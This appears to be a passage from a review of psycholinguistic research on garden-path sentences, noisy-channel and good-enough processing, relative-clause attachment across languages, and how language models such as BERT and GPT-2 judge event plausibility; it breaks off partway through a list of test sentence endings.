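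Constraint-based theory was right that meaning has an effect before the disambiguating words arrive, and that this effect depends on the other cues present. The stronger claim from 1994, that a sufficiently good semantic cue eliminates the garden path, holds for some materials and measures but not others. Clifton and colleagues, several of whom worked on the garden-path side, observed in a 2016 review that the field moved on to other questions without fully absorbing the later findings. A language model that matches human readers should show a garden path that plausibility can shrink when the contrast is sharp and the verb allows it. A model that never misread "the evidence examined", or that ignored the difference between evidence and a defendant, would be unlike the readers in these experiments.

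## When does plausibility override what a sentence says?

Readers often finish a garden-path sentence feeling sure that they understood it, yet report an event that it doesn't describe, even though the grammar allows only one meaning. They sometimes do the same with sentences that contain no garden path, such as "The dog was bitten by the man".

### Misreadings that outlast the garden path

In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers first take "the deer" as the object of "hunted". But "ran" needs a subject, and only "the deer" is available. After full reanalysis, the deer is running and the man is hunting something the sentence doesn't name. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) asked readers "Did the man hunt the deer?" to test whether they completed this reanalysis, and counted "yes" as an error.

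In one experiment, 36 students read whole sentences at their own pace. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for sentences with a short phrase ("the deer") and a long one ("the deer that was brown and graceful").

| Sentence | Short phrase | Long phrase |
|---|---|---|
| While Bill hunted the deer … ran into the woods | 28.6 | 43.7 |
| While Bill hunted the deer … paced in the zoo | 11.1 | 31.4 |
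| While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer … ran into the woods | 10.7 | 16.3 |

Students made clearly fewer errors when the wrong reading was implausible, such as a man hunting a deer in a zoo. They made more errors when the phrase was longer, because a longer phrase keeps readers committed to the wrong analysis for longer. After the plausible garden paths, they rated their confidence in wrong answers at about 3.2 out of 4, close to their confidence in right ones, so they were not guessing.

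Readers had also revised the sentence at least partly. In a second experiment, students read sentences like "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor". They said 62 per cent of the time that Harry chewed the steak, but only 12 per cent denied that the steak fell. Many had evidently taken the steak to be both what Harry chewed and what fell.

These answers may be sensible guesses, since if Harry is chewing and there is a steak, he is probably chewing the steak. Christianson and colleagues checked this by reversing the clauses to remove the garden path, as in "The brown and juicy steak fell to the floor as Harry chewed". People still answered "yes" 49 per cent of the time. Ordinary inference could therefore explain most of the errors in that experiment, with the garden path adding about 13 percentage points.

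Verbs like "dress" give much better evidence. Without an object, "Anna dressed" means that Anna dressed herself, so readers don't have to infer an unnamed person. After sentences like "While Anna dressed the baby … spit up on the bed", with a description of the baby in place of the ellipsis, 65.6 per cent of answers indicated that Anna dressed the baby. With the clauses reversed, only 12.5 per cent did. The experiment had just 16 participants and 12 sentences of this kind, but guessing would not easily explain a 53-point difference.

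*Good enough processing*, a 2024 review, describes a similar check in Japanese. The experiment used sentences like Arai and Nakamura's about the baby, the actress and the spilled milk. These sentences name the person who spilled the milk, so readers don't have to infer who did it. The review reports that readers' first interpretation still persisted.

Christianson and colleagues blamed incomplete reanalysis, which could mean that readers never build the correct structure, or that they build it but keep the old reading too. *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (Slattery, Sturt and colleagues, 2013) reports two eye-tracking experiments designed to separate these possibilities and argues for the second. A reader can therefore parse the whole sentence correctly and still remember that Anna dressed the baby.

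### Good-enough processing

In experiments published in 2003, Fernanda Ferreira had people listen to sentences with no temporary ambiguity and then name either the "do-er" or the "acted-on". Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010) report in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming* that people understood plausible passives more accurately than implausible ones, but plausibility did not affect their accuracy on active sentences.

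Ferreira's explanation is that people use two shortcuts alongside full grammatical analysis. In one, they take the first noun as the agent and the second as the patient. In the other, they choose the roles that best fit their world knowledge. The table shows who bites under each shortcut.

| Sentence | Grammar | Word-order shortcut | Plausibility shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | dog | dog | dog |
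| The man bit the dog | man | man | dog |
| The man was bitten by the dog | dog | man | dog |
| The dog was bitten by the man | man | dog | dog |

Both shortcuts give the same wrong answer only in the last sentence, so it should cause the most errors. Ferreira had to give word order more weight than plausibility to fit her results. According to this good-enough account, people usually rely on a full parse but sometimes settle for a meaning that the shortcuts supply, without checking it against the parse.

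The 2010 experiment repeated the test with 72 people and sentences such as "The angler was caught by the fish". Participants answered yes or no to questions like "Catcher = fish?", which repeat neither active nor passive wording. They were right 88 per cent of the time after plausible sentences and 79 per cent after implausible ones. Accuracy was 86 per cent after active sentences and 80 per cent after passive ones.

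Christianson, Luke and Ferreira say that their results generally replicate the 2003 findings, but the replication is weaker than that suggests. Implausibility lowered accuracy by about nine points. The good-enough account predicts a larger drop for passives than for actives, but this time that interaction was not significant. People also got only 88 per cent of the unrelated filler sentences right, so some of the errors probably reflect an odd task.

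A second measure in the same experiment didn't depend on answering the question correctly. After each question, participants described a drawing. People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard, so the descriptions could indicate which structure they had in mind. Participants produced more passive descriptions after plausible passives, as expected, but also after implausible actives. Some listeners may have turned "The fish caught the angler" into "The fish was caught by the angler". If so, plausibility can change the structure people have in mind as well as the answer they give. But the question came between the sentence and the drawing, so listeners could have revised the sentence while answering the question.

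### Noisy-channel inference

On the other main account, a non-literal reading is a reasonable guess about what the speaker meant, since speakers drop words and listeners mishear them. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, proposed that people allow for such errors by weighing how likely a speaker is to intend a meaning against how likely it is that an error produced the words received.

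Bayes' rule gives the calculation. For an intended sentence sᵢ and a perceived sentence sₚ:

P(sᵢ | sₚ) = P(sᵢ) × P(sₚ | sᵢ) / Σⱼ P(sⱼ) × P(sₚ | sⱼ)

P(sᵢ) is the prior, the probability that someone would intend the sentence sᵢ. P(sₚ | sᵢ) is the likelihood, the probability of receiving these words if someone intended sᵢ. The denominator sums over all the candidate sentences so that their probabilities add up to 1.

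Take "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Literally, the candle receives the daughter. But a speaker who meant "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" need only have dropped "to". With invented numbers and just these two candidates:

| Intended meaning | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The daughter receives the candle | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.0495 | 0.84 |
| The candle receives the daughter | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.16 |

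The plausible meaning is much more probable, even though the words fit it badly. If it would take two independent errors to turn the plausible sentence into the perceived one, the likelihood for the plausible meaning falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, and its posterior falls to about 0.21, so the literal reading becomes more probable. If one error is enough, but the speaker often says strange things and the prior for the literal meaning rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the two readings are equally probable.

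Gibson and colleagues tested these predictions with comprehension questions about implausible sentences. "The ball kicked the girl" needs two missing words restored ("was" and "by") to become a plausible passive. Other sentences needed only one word added or removed. Gibson (2016), in *Language processing over a noisy channel*, gives the share of literal answers:

| Implausible sentences | Literal answers (%) |
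|---|---|
| Two edits needed | 93.4 |
| One edit needed | 56.1 |
| – a word seems to be missing | 46.0 |
| – a word seems to have been added | 66.1 |
| One edit needed, half the filler sentences contain errors | 42.7 |
| One edit needed, more of the sentences are implausible | 72.6 |

All of the differences go in the predicted direction. The difference between missing and added words is expected because a speaker can only drop a word that was in the sentence, but could add almost any word. Any particular accidental addition, such as the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", is therefore less likely than a particular omission.

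Accents have a similar effect. In a later experiment, the same two speakers recorded implausible sentences with and without a foreign accent. Listeners inferred the plausible meaning more often from the accented versions, by about 20 per cent for the candle sentences, but showed no significant change for actives and passives. They seem to have assumed that a speaker with an accent makes more small errors, but not errors as large as swapping the kicker and the thing kicked.

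### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts allow plausibility to override grammar, and many results fit either. They differ in what they predict when only the surrounding sentences change. Typing errors in other sentences give a reader reason to expect another error, but not to rely more on the word-order shortcut. The fall in literal answers from 56.1 to 42.7 per cent is therefore good evidence for noisy-channel inference. Ryskin and colleagues added to this evidence in 2018 by asking readers to correct sentences. The corrections varied with the kinds of error readers had seen in other sentences, such as missing, added or swapped words.

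Passives distinguish the accounts more directly. On the good-enough account, people should misread "The girl was kicked by the ball" very often, since both shortcuts make the girl the kicker. Gibson and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of answers were literal.

Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, found much the same in German. German can put the object first, and marks it with "den" where the subject has "der". "Den Dackel hat der Knochen gegessen" means that the bone has eaten the dachshund, but swapping the two articles gives a sensible sentence in the usual order. People often answered as if they had read the swapped version. They rarely gave implausible passives or implausible subject-first sentences a plausible reading. Ferreira's word-order shortcut can explain the object-first result, but it wrongly predicts the same result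 for passives.

A difference in materials might reconcile some of these findings. Some sentences describe impossible events, such as a ball kicking or a bone eating, while others describe merely unusual ones, such as a man biting a dog. Christianson, Luke and Ferreira chose unusual events for their 2010 experiment because these had caused the most misinterpretation in 2003, more than impossible events such as a cheese eating a mouse. Neither account seems to predict this. Under the noisy-channel account, people should abandon the literal reading more readily when an event is impossible, because it has a lower prior. Perhaps impossible events are more noticeable, and people who notice the oddity take care to answer literally.

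The noisy-channel account also has trouble with the sentence about Anna and the baby. A reader could infer that the writer dropped a pronoun and meant "While Anna dressed the baby, it spit up on the bed". But a reader could just as easily infer a dropped pronoun in the reversed version, "The baby spit up on the bed while Anna dressed (it)", and there readers answered that Anna dressed the baby only 12.5 per cent of the time. The order matters so much because readers of the original sentence first build the wrong analysis, which an inference about missing words doesn't capture.

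A more general worry is how freely researchers can adjust the account. The 2013 version considered only added and missing words. In 2016, Till Poppels and Roger Levy tested "The package fell from the floor to the table", which takes four such edits to make plausible, and people often took it to mean that the package fell to the floor. Poppels and Levy concluded that readers also consider swapped words. In *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese* (2023), Zhan, Chen and colleagues then proposed that swaps are less likely across a main verb, which explains why people don't swap the girl and the ball.

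Their Mandarin results did follow the expected order. People made the most inferences when one small word was missing or added, fewer when they had to swap nouns across a preposition, and fewest when they had to swap them across a main verb. But Bader and Meng found that people often swapped the nouns when asked to correct implausible sentences, though they rarely seemed to do so when answering questions. Bader and Meng suggest that the task changes the prior that people give to implausible sentences. This is reasonable because being told to correct a sentence implies that something is wrong with it. However, the account needs independent measures of the prior and the error rate to make predictions that could prove wrong.

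### What brain potentials add

In 2005, Albert Kim and Lee Osterhout found no significant N400 effect at "devouring" in "The hearty meal was devouring the kids". Meals don't devour anything, and a word that fits its context badly usually produces a larger N400. "Devouring" produced a larger P600 instead, as if the sentence contained a grammatical error. A year later, Marieke van Herten and colleagues reported the same pattern for phrases like "the fox that shot the poacher".

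Kim and Osterhout concluded that people can combine words by meaning alone. "Meal" and "devour" together suggest a sensible event, so they don't produce the N400 effect expected from a problem of meaning. The difficulty arises when the grammar conflicts with that meaning. Ferreira and her co-authors cite these results as support for separate semantic and grammatical routes.

In 2013, Wing-Yee Chow and Colin Phillips offered an explanation that needs fewer assumptions than a separate semantic route, based on experiments in Mandarin. Reversing the roles left the N400 unchanged when the nouns and verb could make a sensible event in the other order, but an N400 effect appeared when they could not. They argued that the close association between the words keeps the N400 small. "Meal" makes "devour" easier to process whether the meal is eating or being eaten, so the missing effect doesn't mean that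 readers briefly believed the plausible version. If they are right, the N400 shows that the brain's early response is slow to use thematic roles, not that plausibility has overridden the sentence.

In their noisy-channel explanation, Gibson and his collaborators link the P600 to correcting an error. They had 24 people read "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing …" with different endings. "Hearse", which resembles no suitable word, produced only an N400. "Anecdotes", which is wrongly plural, produced a P600. "Antidote", which makes no sense here but looks like "anecdote", produced both an N400 and a P600.

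The older view of the P600 as a response to grammar alone does not explain why one occurs at "antidote". The idea that readers are correcting the sentence also fits "the meal was devouring", where they only have to change the verb's ending to get "devoured". The fox sentence is harder to explain, because restoring "the fox that was shot by the poacher" takes two added words, the sort of repair that people hardly ever made when they answered questions. People may attempt more corrections than they accept.

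### No head injury is too trivial to be ignored

"No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that we should ignore all head injuries, but most people take it to mean that we should treat them all. It has the same structure as "No missile is too small to be banned", which means that even the smallest missile is fit to be banned, so we should ban them all. By the same reasoning, even the most trivial head injury is fit to be ignored. Peter Wason and Shuli Reich, who published the head injury sentence in 1979, asked people to paraphrase it, and fewer than one in ten got it right. Many people can't see the literal meaning even after someone explains it.

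One explanation, good-enough processing, is that the reader loses track of the negatives. "No", "too", "trivial" and "ignored" all have some negative meaning, and a reader who can't combine them falls back on what everyone knows about head injuries. Eye-tracking studies partly support this, because readers don't slow down where the literal meaning should start to look wrong. Another explanation, the noisy-channel account, is that the reader treats one of the negatives as the writer's mistake.

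The second explanation does not easily account for the size of the effect. Over 90 per cent of people miss the literal meaning of the head-injury sentence, while Bader and Meng put the share in the 2013 experiment at about half for sentences like the candle one, which lack only a "to". Yet repairing the head-injury sentence means replacing a content word ("ignored" with "treated") or several small ones ("too trivial to be" with "so trivial as to be"), and these should be less likely errors than one missing word. It seems more likely that most readers never work out the literal meaning, and so never have two readings to weigh.

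Some linguists think that "No X is too Y to Z" has become an idiom with its own meaning. But the missile sentence has the same form, and most people understand it correctly. If the idiomatic meaning applies only when the literal one is absurd, people still need world knowledge to tell which is meant.

### Do the questions cause the errors?

The question "Did the man hunt the deer?" describes the wrong reading to someone who may have given it up a second earlier, so it could revive that reading or simply invite a guess. Christianson and colleagues partly addressed this objection by asking the same question after control sentences with no garden path, and got fewer errors. But the question might still do more harm after a garden-path sentence, when there is a recent misreading to revive.

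Nikole Patson and colleagues responded in 2009 by dropping the questions and asking people to paraphrase garden-path sentences. Many paraphrases still mixed the two readings, with the man hunting the deer and the deer running away. No question had suggested to these people that the man hunted the deer, so the questions can't be the sole cause of the mistake. But paraphrasing relies on memory, so it can't show whether people had already made the mistake when they finished reading.

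The objection is stronger for the passives. Bader and Meng have argued in earlier work that people understand these sentences correctly and go wrong afterwards, when the task makes them pick out an agent or a patient. Reading times fit that view. In four self-paced reading experiments, people read the verb faster in passives than in actives, yet made more errors on questions about passives. When a second sentence followed from either the correct or the reversed event, people showed no sign of having reversed the passives. Implausible passives are therefore much weaker evidence of misreading than garden paths, where readers did build the wrong meaning at some point.

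When a sentence seemed to be missing one small word, people gave the literal, grammatically correct answer only 46 per cent of the time. A language model that always gave that answer would therefore be more accurate than people, but it would respond less like them.

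## How do people attach relative clauses in different languages?

In "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard", either the son or the man could have the beard, so researchers can only ask which reading people prefer. Late Closure predicts low attachment (to the man) in every language, because the principle is supposed to follow from memory limits that all readers share. In 1988, Fernando Cuetos and Don Mitchell reported that Spanish readers usually attach high (to the son). Psycholinguists still disagree about whether the principle is wrong or something in Spanish masks its effect.

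### The servant and the actress

The best-known sentence from the 1988 study is "Someone shot the servant of the actress who was on the balcony". *Estrategias de análisis sintáctico en el procesamiento de frases* (Carreiras, 1992) reports that Spanish speakers who answered a questionnaire put the servant on the balcony 63 per cent of the time. *Recency preference in the human sentence processing mechanism* (Gibson, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 1996) reports that English speakers who answered a similar questionnaire chose the actress more often.

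Cuetos and Mitchell also looked for the preference during reading. Spanish readers saw the sentence in three parts, the last of which was "con su marido" ("with her husband"). When the servant was a man, world knowledge suggested that the husband was the actress's. Readers spent longer on the last part in this case than when the servant was a woman, who could also have a husband. They had apparently taken the servant to be the person on the balcony and then had to switch to the actress.

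Sixty-three per cent is a modest majority, and the evidence from English is weaker still. In Charles Clifton and Lyn Frazier's questionnaire, 38 English speakers chose the first noun 55 per cent of the time when "of" joined the two nouns, and 36 per cent when "near" or "with" did. Gibson and colleagues nevertheless cite a reading experiment from Clifton's 1988 work as evidence for low attachment in English. In 1993, Carreiras and Clifton again found high attachment in Spanish, but their English-speaking readers, who were American rather than British like Cuetos and Mitchell's, showed no preference.

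In *Bilingual Sentence Processing*, Eva Fernández (2003) ran parallel tests in English and Spanish, using the sentences with "was" and "were" described in the first section. She compared a speeded reading task with a questionnaire that people could answer at leisure. In the speeded task, people who spoke only English and people who spoke only Spanish both preferred low attachment. The languages differed only in the questionnaire, where both groups moved towards high attachment but the Spanish speakers chose the high noun more often. On this evidence, people may follow Late Closure at first in both languages, and the well-known difference between the languages comes from what they do afterwards.

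### Reported preferences

*Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) lists the preferences that researchers have reported. Most of the list comes from a review in *A novel argument for the universality of parsing principles* (Grillo and Costa, 2014).

| Reported preference | Languages |
|---|---|
| Low | Arabic, Basque, Chinese, English, Norwegian, Romanian, Swedish |
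| High | Afrikaans, Dutch, French, Galician, Greek, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Serbo-Croatian, Spanish |
| Both, in different studies | Bulgarian, German, Portuguese |

The table makes the results look more settled than they are. English is in the low row despite the 1993 results from American readers. Japanese is in the high row, although Yuki Kamide and Mitchell found in 1997 that readers' final choices did not match the evidence from their reading times. Turkish, the language of Karakaş's 2026 experiment, is not in the table, and researchers disagree about it too.

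Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Turkish and Tatar, a relative of Turkish, put the relative clause before both nouns. *Relative Clause Processing and Attachment Resolution across Languages* (Sokolova and Levandovski, 2024) gives a Tatar example whose words come in the order "coffee drinking woman's mother". As in the English phrase "the coffee-drinking woman's mother", either the woman or her mother may be the coffee drinker. "Woman" is the low noun and "mother" is the high one.

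A reader who always chose the nearest noun would attach low in both Spanish and Japanese, but one who always chose the first noun would attach high in Spanish and low in Japanese. Results given in terms of "first" and "second" nouns must therefore be converted to high and low before the two languages can be compared. Spanish readers have seen both nouns by the time they reach the clause, whereas Japanese readers see the clause first, then the low noun, then the high one. To attach high, Japanese readers must either wait or give up an attachment they have already made.

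### What could pull readers to the high noun?

Spanish readers follow Late Closure in other sentences. In the Spanish for "John said Bill died yesterday", they take "yesterday" to be when Bill died, as English readers do. Gibson and colleagues therefore proposed that a preference for recent words operates in both languages but competes with a second preference, predicate proximity. This is a preference for attaching new material as close as possible, in the sentence's structure, to the head of a predicate, such as the main verb. In "shot the servant of the actress", it favours attaching the relative clause to "servant".

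They tested the idea in Spanish with phrases containing three nouns, such as "the lamp near the painting of the house that was damaged". In each version they made only one noun singular, so that the clause could attach only to that noun. The 24 Spanish speakers accepted attachment to "house" most readily, then "lamp", then "painting". A single preference for high or low attachment would have ranked "painting" second. Two opposing preferences explain the observed order well, because neither favours the middle noun. This explanation leaves open why predicate proximity should count for more in Spanish than in English.

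One explanation is that people attach a relative clause in the way that has most often been right in the language they have heard and read. Gibson and Schutze (1999) trace this exposure account back to the contrast between Spanish and English. The account predicts that corpus counts will match readers' choices. Pozniak, Hemforth and colleagues (2019) note in *Seeing events vs. entities* that a 1996 study found such a match for English and Spanish, but the results of a 1998 study of Dutch don't fit the prediction. They add that the corpus studies ignored the length of the clause and the relation between the nouns, both of which affect attachment. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that exposure causes readers' preferences, since writers may avoid an attachment because readers find it hard.

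Janet Fodor's account is based on rhythm. People reading silently seem to imagine a sentence's intonation, and a long relative clause tends to form its own phrase, with a pause before it. Fodor proposed that readers prefer to attach a clause to something of similar weight, so they attach a short clause such as "who drank" to "the king" and a long one about attending lavish court gatherings to "the son of the king". The account predicts more high attachment for longer clauses in every language, and different attachment preferences in languages with different rhythms.

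Barbara Hemforth and colleagues tested length and position in 2015, in English, French, German and Spanish. They used sets like these:

- The relative of the actor who drank hated the cameraman.
- The relative of the actor who too frequently drank hated the cameraman.
- The cameraman hated the relative of the actor who drank.
- The cameraman hated the relative of the actor who too frequently drank.

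Participants filled in the blank in sentences such as "The ___ drank". Long clauses raised the share of high attachment, especially in German and Spanish and when the two nouns were the object of the sentence. Objects usually carry new information, which may draw attention to their main noun. Attachment stayed low in English and high in French, but changed with the condition in German and Spanish. Lee and colleagues say the Spanish speakers in this experiment preferred low attachment overall, although they list Spanish among the high-attachment languages.

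The relation between the nouns matters too. Elizabeth Gilboy, Josep Maria Sopena, Clifton and Frazier varied the nouns and prepositions in a 1995 questionnaire, and English and Spanish speakers' choices shifted in the same direction. Spanish speakers still chose the high noun more often overall. Frazier and Clifton built their construal theory around such results. As Dussias (2003) explains in *Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution in L2 Learners*, readers link a relative clause loosely to the last stretch of the sentence that received a thematic role, then use meaning and context to choose a noun within it, rather than attaching the clause at once by Late Closure. "Of" gives the second noun no new role, so both nouns in "the servant of the actress" are available. "With" gives the second noun its own role and leaves only that noun available, which explains the drop in high-noun choices from 55 to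 36 per cent in the English questionnaire.

Construal theory also has an explanation for English. An English speaker who means that the servant was on the balcony can say "the actress's servant who was on the balcony", which is unambiguous. A listener who instead hears "the servant of the actress who was on the balcony" can infer that the speaker probably meant that the actress was on the balcony. Spanish has no such possessive, so Spanish listeners have no reason to draw that inference.

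### Pseudo-relatives

Grillo and Costa suspect that many of the experiments unintentionally compared different structures. In French, "Jean a vu l'homme qui courait" can mean that Jean saw the man who was running, with an ordinary relative clause that identifies the man. It can also mean that Jean saw an event, the man running. Linguists call the clause in this second reading a pseudo-relative, which has the same words as a relative clause but a different structure.

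French speakers can say "Marie l'a vu qui courait" ("Marie saw him running"), although an ordinary relative clause cannot describe "him". They can't replace "saw" with "married" in this sentence, because marrying, unlike seeing, can't have an event as its object.

The distinction matters for attachment because a pseudo-relative can only describe the first noun. If Jean saw the son of the policeman running, the son was running. Grillo and Costa propose that readers prefer the pseudo-relative when the grammar allows it, because its structure is simpler, and otherwise attach low in every language. Spanish, Italian, French, Portuguese, Greek, Dutch and Serbo-Croatian have pseudo-relatives, while English, Basque, Romanian and Chinese do not. This division fits the table of preferences fairly well.

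The best test is to change the main verb, because "saw" and "heard" allow a pseudo-relative but "works with" and "is employed by" do not. Pozniak and colleagues gave 69 French speakers sentences in which Marie heard, or worked for, the son of the policeman "qui parle" ("who is talking"), and asked them who was talking. Grillo and Costa had already run a similar comparison in Italian, and Aguilar and Grillo ran one with 40 Spanish speakers in *Spanish is not different*.

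| Language | High attachment, pseudo-relative possible (%) | High attachment, pseudo-relative impossible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.6 | 24.2 |
| French | 61 | 28 |
| Spanish | 44–51 | 29–35 |

Changing the verb in the same way had no such effect in English. French speakers also rated sentences lower when a clash of tenses ruled out the pseudo-relative after a verb like "see", but English speakers did not. Speakers of languages that allow pseudo-relatives evidently consider them, so a study that ignores pseudo-relatives will overstate how much attachment differs between languages.

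They may not explain the Spanish preference. *The actress was not on the balcony* (De Pedis, Zawiszewski and Laka, 2025) reports two preregistered reading experiments in Spanish. In one, the verb's number (singular or plural) determined whether a shopkeeper or his grandson was smoking outside a hospital. The 153 participants included in the analysis named the right person 86 per cent of the time when the grammar required high attachment and 61 per cent when it required low attachment. It made no difference whether the sentence said that Carmen had seen the grandson or called him. In the other experiment, the sentences were fully ambiguous, and people chose the high noun more than half the time after both kinds of verb.

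De Pedis and colleagues also object that the pseudo-relative account predicts high attachment almost every time a pseudo-relative is possible, and that no published study has found a rate near that. This objection is too strict, because Grillo and Costa's claim holds only when everything else is equal. De Pedis and colleagues' own null result is harder to dismiss. The studies used different kinds of comparison verbs, since "called" describes a single event and "works with" a lasting state, but nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement.

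Pseudo-relatives can hardly explain high attachment in the sentences that started the debate. "Shot at" is not a verb of perception. Neither is "interviewed", in another well-known example from Cuetos and Mitchell's work, about a journalist who interviewed the daughter of the colonel "que tuvo el accidente" ("who had the accident"). "Tuvo" also presents the accident as a completed event, which pseudo-relatives do not normally allow. Pseudo-relatives also cannot explain high attachment in German, Russian and Bulgarian, which do not have them. For those languages, Aguilar and Grillo point instead to the comma before the relative clause and the use of relative pronouns.

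### How plausibility enters

Carreiras showed how easily meaning can reverse the Spanish preference. He gave 44 students Cuetos and Mitchell's sentences, some with a word or two changed to suit the second noun. For example, in the sentence about the actress and the servant, a stage ("escenario") replaced the balcony. Half the students saw a comma before the relative clause. The table shows how many of the 26 sentences they attached high, on average.

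| | Original sentences | Changed to suit the second noun |
|---|---|---|
| No comma | 17.4 | 9.2 |
| Comma | 21.5 | 15.3 |

Without a comma, the change shifted readers' preference from the high noun to the low noun. In four further experiments that measured reading times, Carreiras found that readers at first attached the clause high, and that content and punctuation affected only the final interpretation. This agrees with garden-path theory that meaning plays a role late, but contradicts Late Closure, which predicts that readers first attach the clause low. It also conflicts with the results of Fernández, whose Spanish readers at first attached low.

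The main verb can also supply a semantic cue. In "Alberto envied the colleague of the governor who was dating my cousin", readers may take the relative clause as the reason for the envy and so attach it to "colleague". Hannah Rohde and colleagues found in 2011 that verbs that invite an explanation, such as "envy", increase this high attachment.

Plausibility also affects how long people take to read the clause. Matthew Traxler, Martin Pickering and Clifton tracked readers' eyes in 1998 with sentences like these:

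- The driver of the car that had the moustache was pretty cool.
- The car of the driver that had the moustache was pretty cool.
- The son of the driver that had the moustache was pretty cool.

Cars don't have moustaches, so world knowledge forces high attachment in the driver sentence and low attachment in the car sentence. In the sentence about the son, either person could have the moustache. People read that fully ambiguous sentence faster than the other two, a result researchers call the ambiguity advantage.

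No fixed rule predicts that the sentence about the son should be easier than the one that requires low attachment. If readers always attached low at first, the two sentences should be equally easy. The result also seems hard to reconcile with the competition model of McRae and colleagues, in which readers take longest to choose between interpretations when the two are nearly tied.

Traxler, Pickering and Clifton explained the advantage as a race. Readers start building both attachments and adopt whichever they finish first, which varies from one occasion to the next. If that attachment is implausible, they have to reanalyse the sentence. If, for example, low attachment finishes first 60 per cent of the time and reanalysis takes 100 milliseconds (both numbers are invented), a sentence that requires high attachment takes an average of 60 extra milliseconds to read, and one that requires low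 attachment takes 40. The ambiguous sentence takes no extra time, because either attachment is acceptable.

According to the underspecification account, readers of the ambiguous sentence may not decide who has the moustache. They understand that somebody has one and move on, which saves time. In the other two sentences they have to decide, because a car cannot have a moustache. This account is close to construal theory, in which the clause is loosely linked to the whole phrase, and to the good-enough processing described in the previous section.

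Benjamin Swets, Timothy Desmet, Clifton and Fernanda Ferreira tested the idea in 2008 by varying the questions readers expected. The ambiguity advantage appeared when people expected superficial questions and shrank when they expected questions about the relative clause, which made them read more carefully. Even then, their answer times suggested that they had not always settled on a noun while reading. Under the race account, there is no obvious reason for the type of question to matter, so underspecification probably explains at least part of the effect.

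If that is right, a forced-choice question sometimes creates the preference it is meant to measure. A reader who never decided who was on the balcony has to decide when the question appears, and can then draw on plausibility, the main topic of the sentence or habit. This may be why Fernández found a difference between English and Spanish only in the questionnaire.

### What a language's preference averages over

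A figure such as 63 per cent high attachment is an average over a particular set of sentences and readers, and it depends on the task. It could come from readers who are unsure about every sentence, or from a set in which about two thirds of the sentences favour the high noun and the rest favour the low one.

Attachment preferences depend partly on which speakers of a language are tested. Dussias tested Spanish speakers who were proficient in English and English speakers who were proficient in Spanish, and both groups favoured low attachment in both languages. In Fernández's questionnaire, bilinguals applied the preferences of their dominant language to their other language. Gibson and colleagues recruited their Spanish speakers from the academic community around Boston, where most of them presumably used English every day. Their preference for attaching the clause to the lowest of three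 nouns may therefore not hold for Spanish speakers in Madrid.

A fair comparison between languages, or between people and a language model, needs the same sentences, the same task and a record of who answered. It also needs a check on plausibility. De Pedis and colleagues asked 120 people to rate simple sentences such as "The grandson was smoking" and "The shopkeeper was smoking", each set in front of the hospital, and discarded pairs in which one noun suited the event better. Sokolova and Levandovski varied plausibility on purpose. In one of their English and Russian examples, either a nanny or a girl could be baking cookies, and the nanny is more likely. In another, either a friend or a neighbour could be talking about football, and neither is more likely. Each sentence appears with both "saw" and "called".

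Translating sentences word for word does not ensure that test materials match across languages. In an English sentence that begins "Bill saw the son of the doctor who", "who" can refer to the son or the doctor. A word-for-word Spanish or Italian version can also allow a third reading, the pseudo-relative, in which the son is always the one who acts. A test built from such translations would show more high attachment in Italian than in English even if speakers of both languages interpreted ordinary relative clauses the same way.

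## Do language models know which events are plausible?

If a model interprets an ambiguous sentence to mean that the woman has the beard, it might not have learned that few women have beards, or it might have learned this but failed to apply it. Researchers can test for this knowledge separately, using pairs of sentences that each have only one grammatical analysis.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

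Much of the later work starts from *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023). The study used 128 sentence pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", where swapping the nouns usually makes the event impossible. In another 129 pairs, like "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the swap only makes the event unlikely. A model was right if it gave the plausible sentence the higher probability. People rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and the researchers checked whether the plausible sentence in each pair had the higher average rating.

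| | Possible against impossible (%) | Likely against unlikely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 95 | 77 |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 95 | 74 |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 98 | 78 |
| GPT-J (2021) | 93 | 75 |
| MPT 30B (2023) | 97 | 84 |
| People's average ratings | 100 | 95 |

Both sentences in a pair contain the same words, so a model has to be sensitive to who tutors whom and can't succeed just because nannies and tutoring often occur together. Four simpler models, including one that only measured how strongly a verb is associated with its subject and object, got between 66 and 90 per cent of the impossible pairs right, but three of the four were at chance on the unlikely pairs.

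The comparison slightly favours people. Each human score averages about 23 ratings, which removes individual mistakes. The researchers also excluded anyone who didn't rate the possible events at least one point above the impossible ones, so people were almost guaranteed to score near 100 per cent on those pairs. But these choices can't explain why the models did so much worse on the unlikely pairs.

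The models may have done worse on the unlikely pairs partly because the difference in plausibility within each pair was smaller. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings differed on average by 0.78 within the impossible pairs but only 0.38 within the unlikely ones. The models may have had trouble with small differences in plausibility, whatever the kind of event. Larger models did better on the unlikely pairs, but MPT, the largest at 30 billion parameters, was still 11 points behind people.

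### The brake and the explorer

Every pair in that test sets a plausible event against an implausible one. A model could pass by recognising typical events, without registering any difference between an event that is unusual and one that can't happen. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested that difference directly. They also varied relatedness, which is how closely a word's meaning is connected with the rest of the sentence. The sentence "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …" had five endings:

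- "doctor" is possible, typical and related.
- "patient" is possible and related, but unusual.
- "guest" is possible, but unusual and unrelated.
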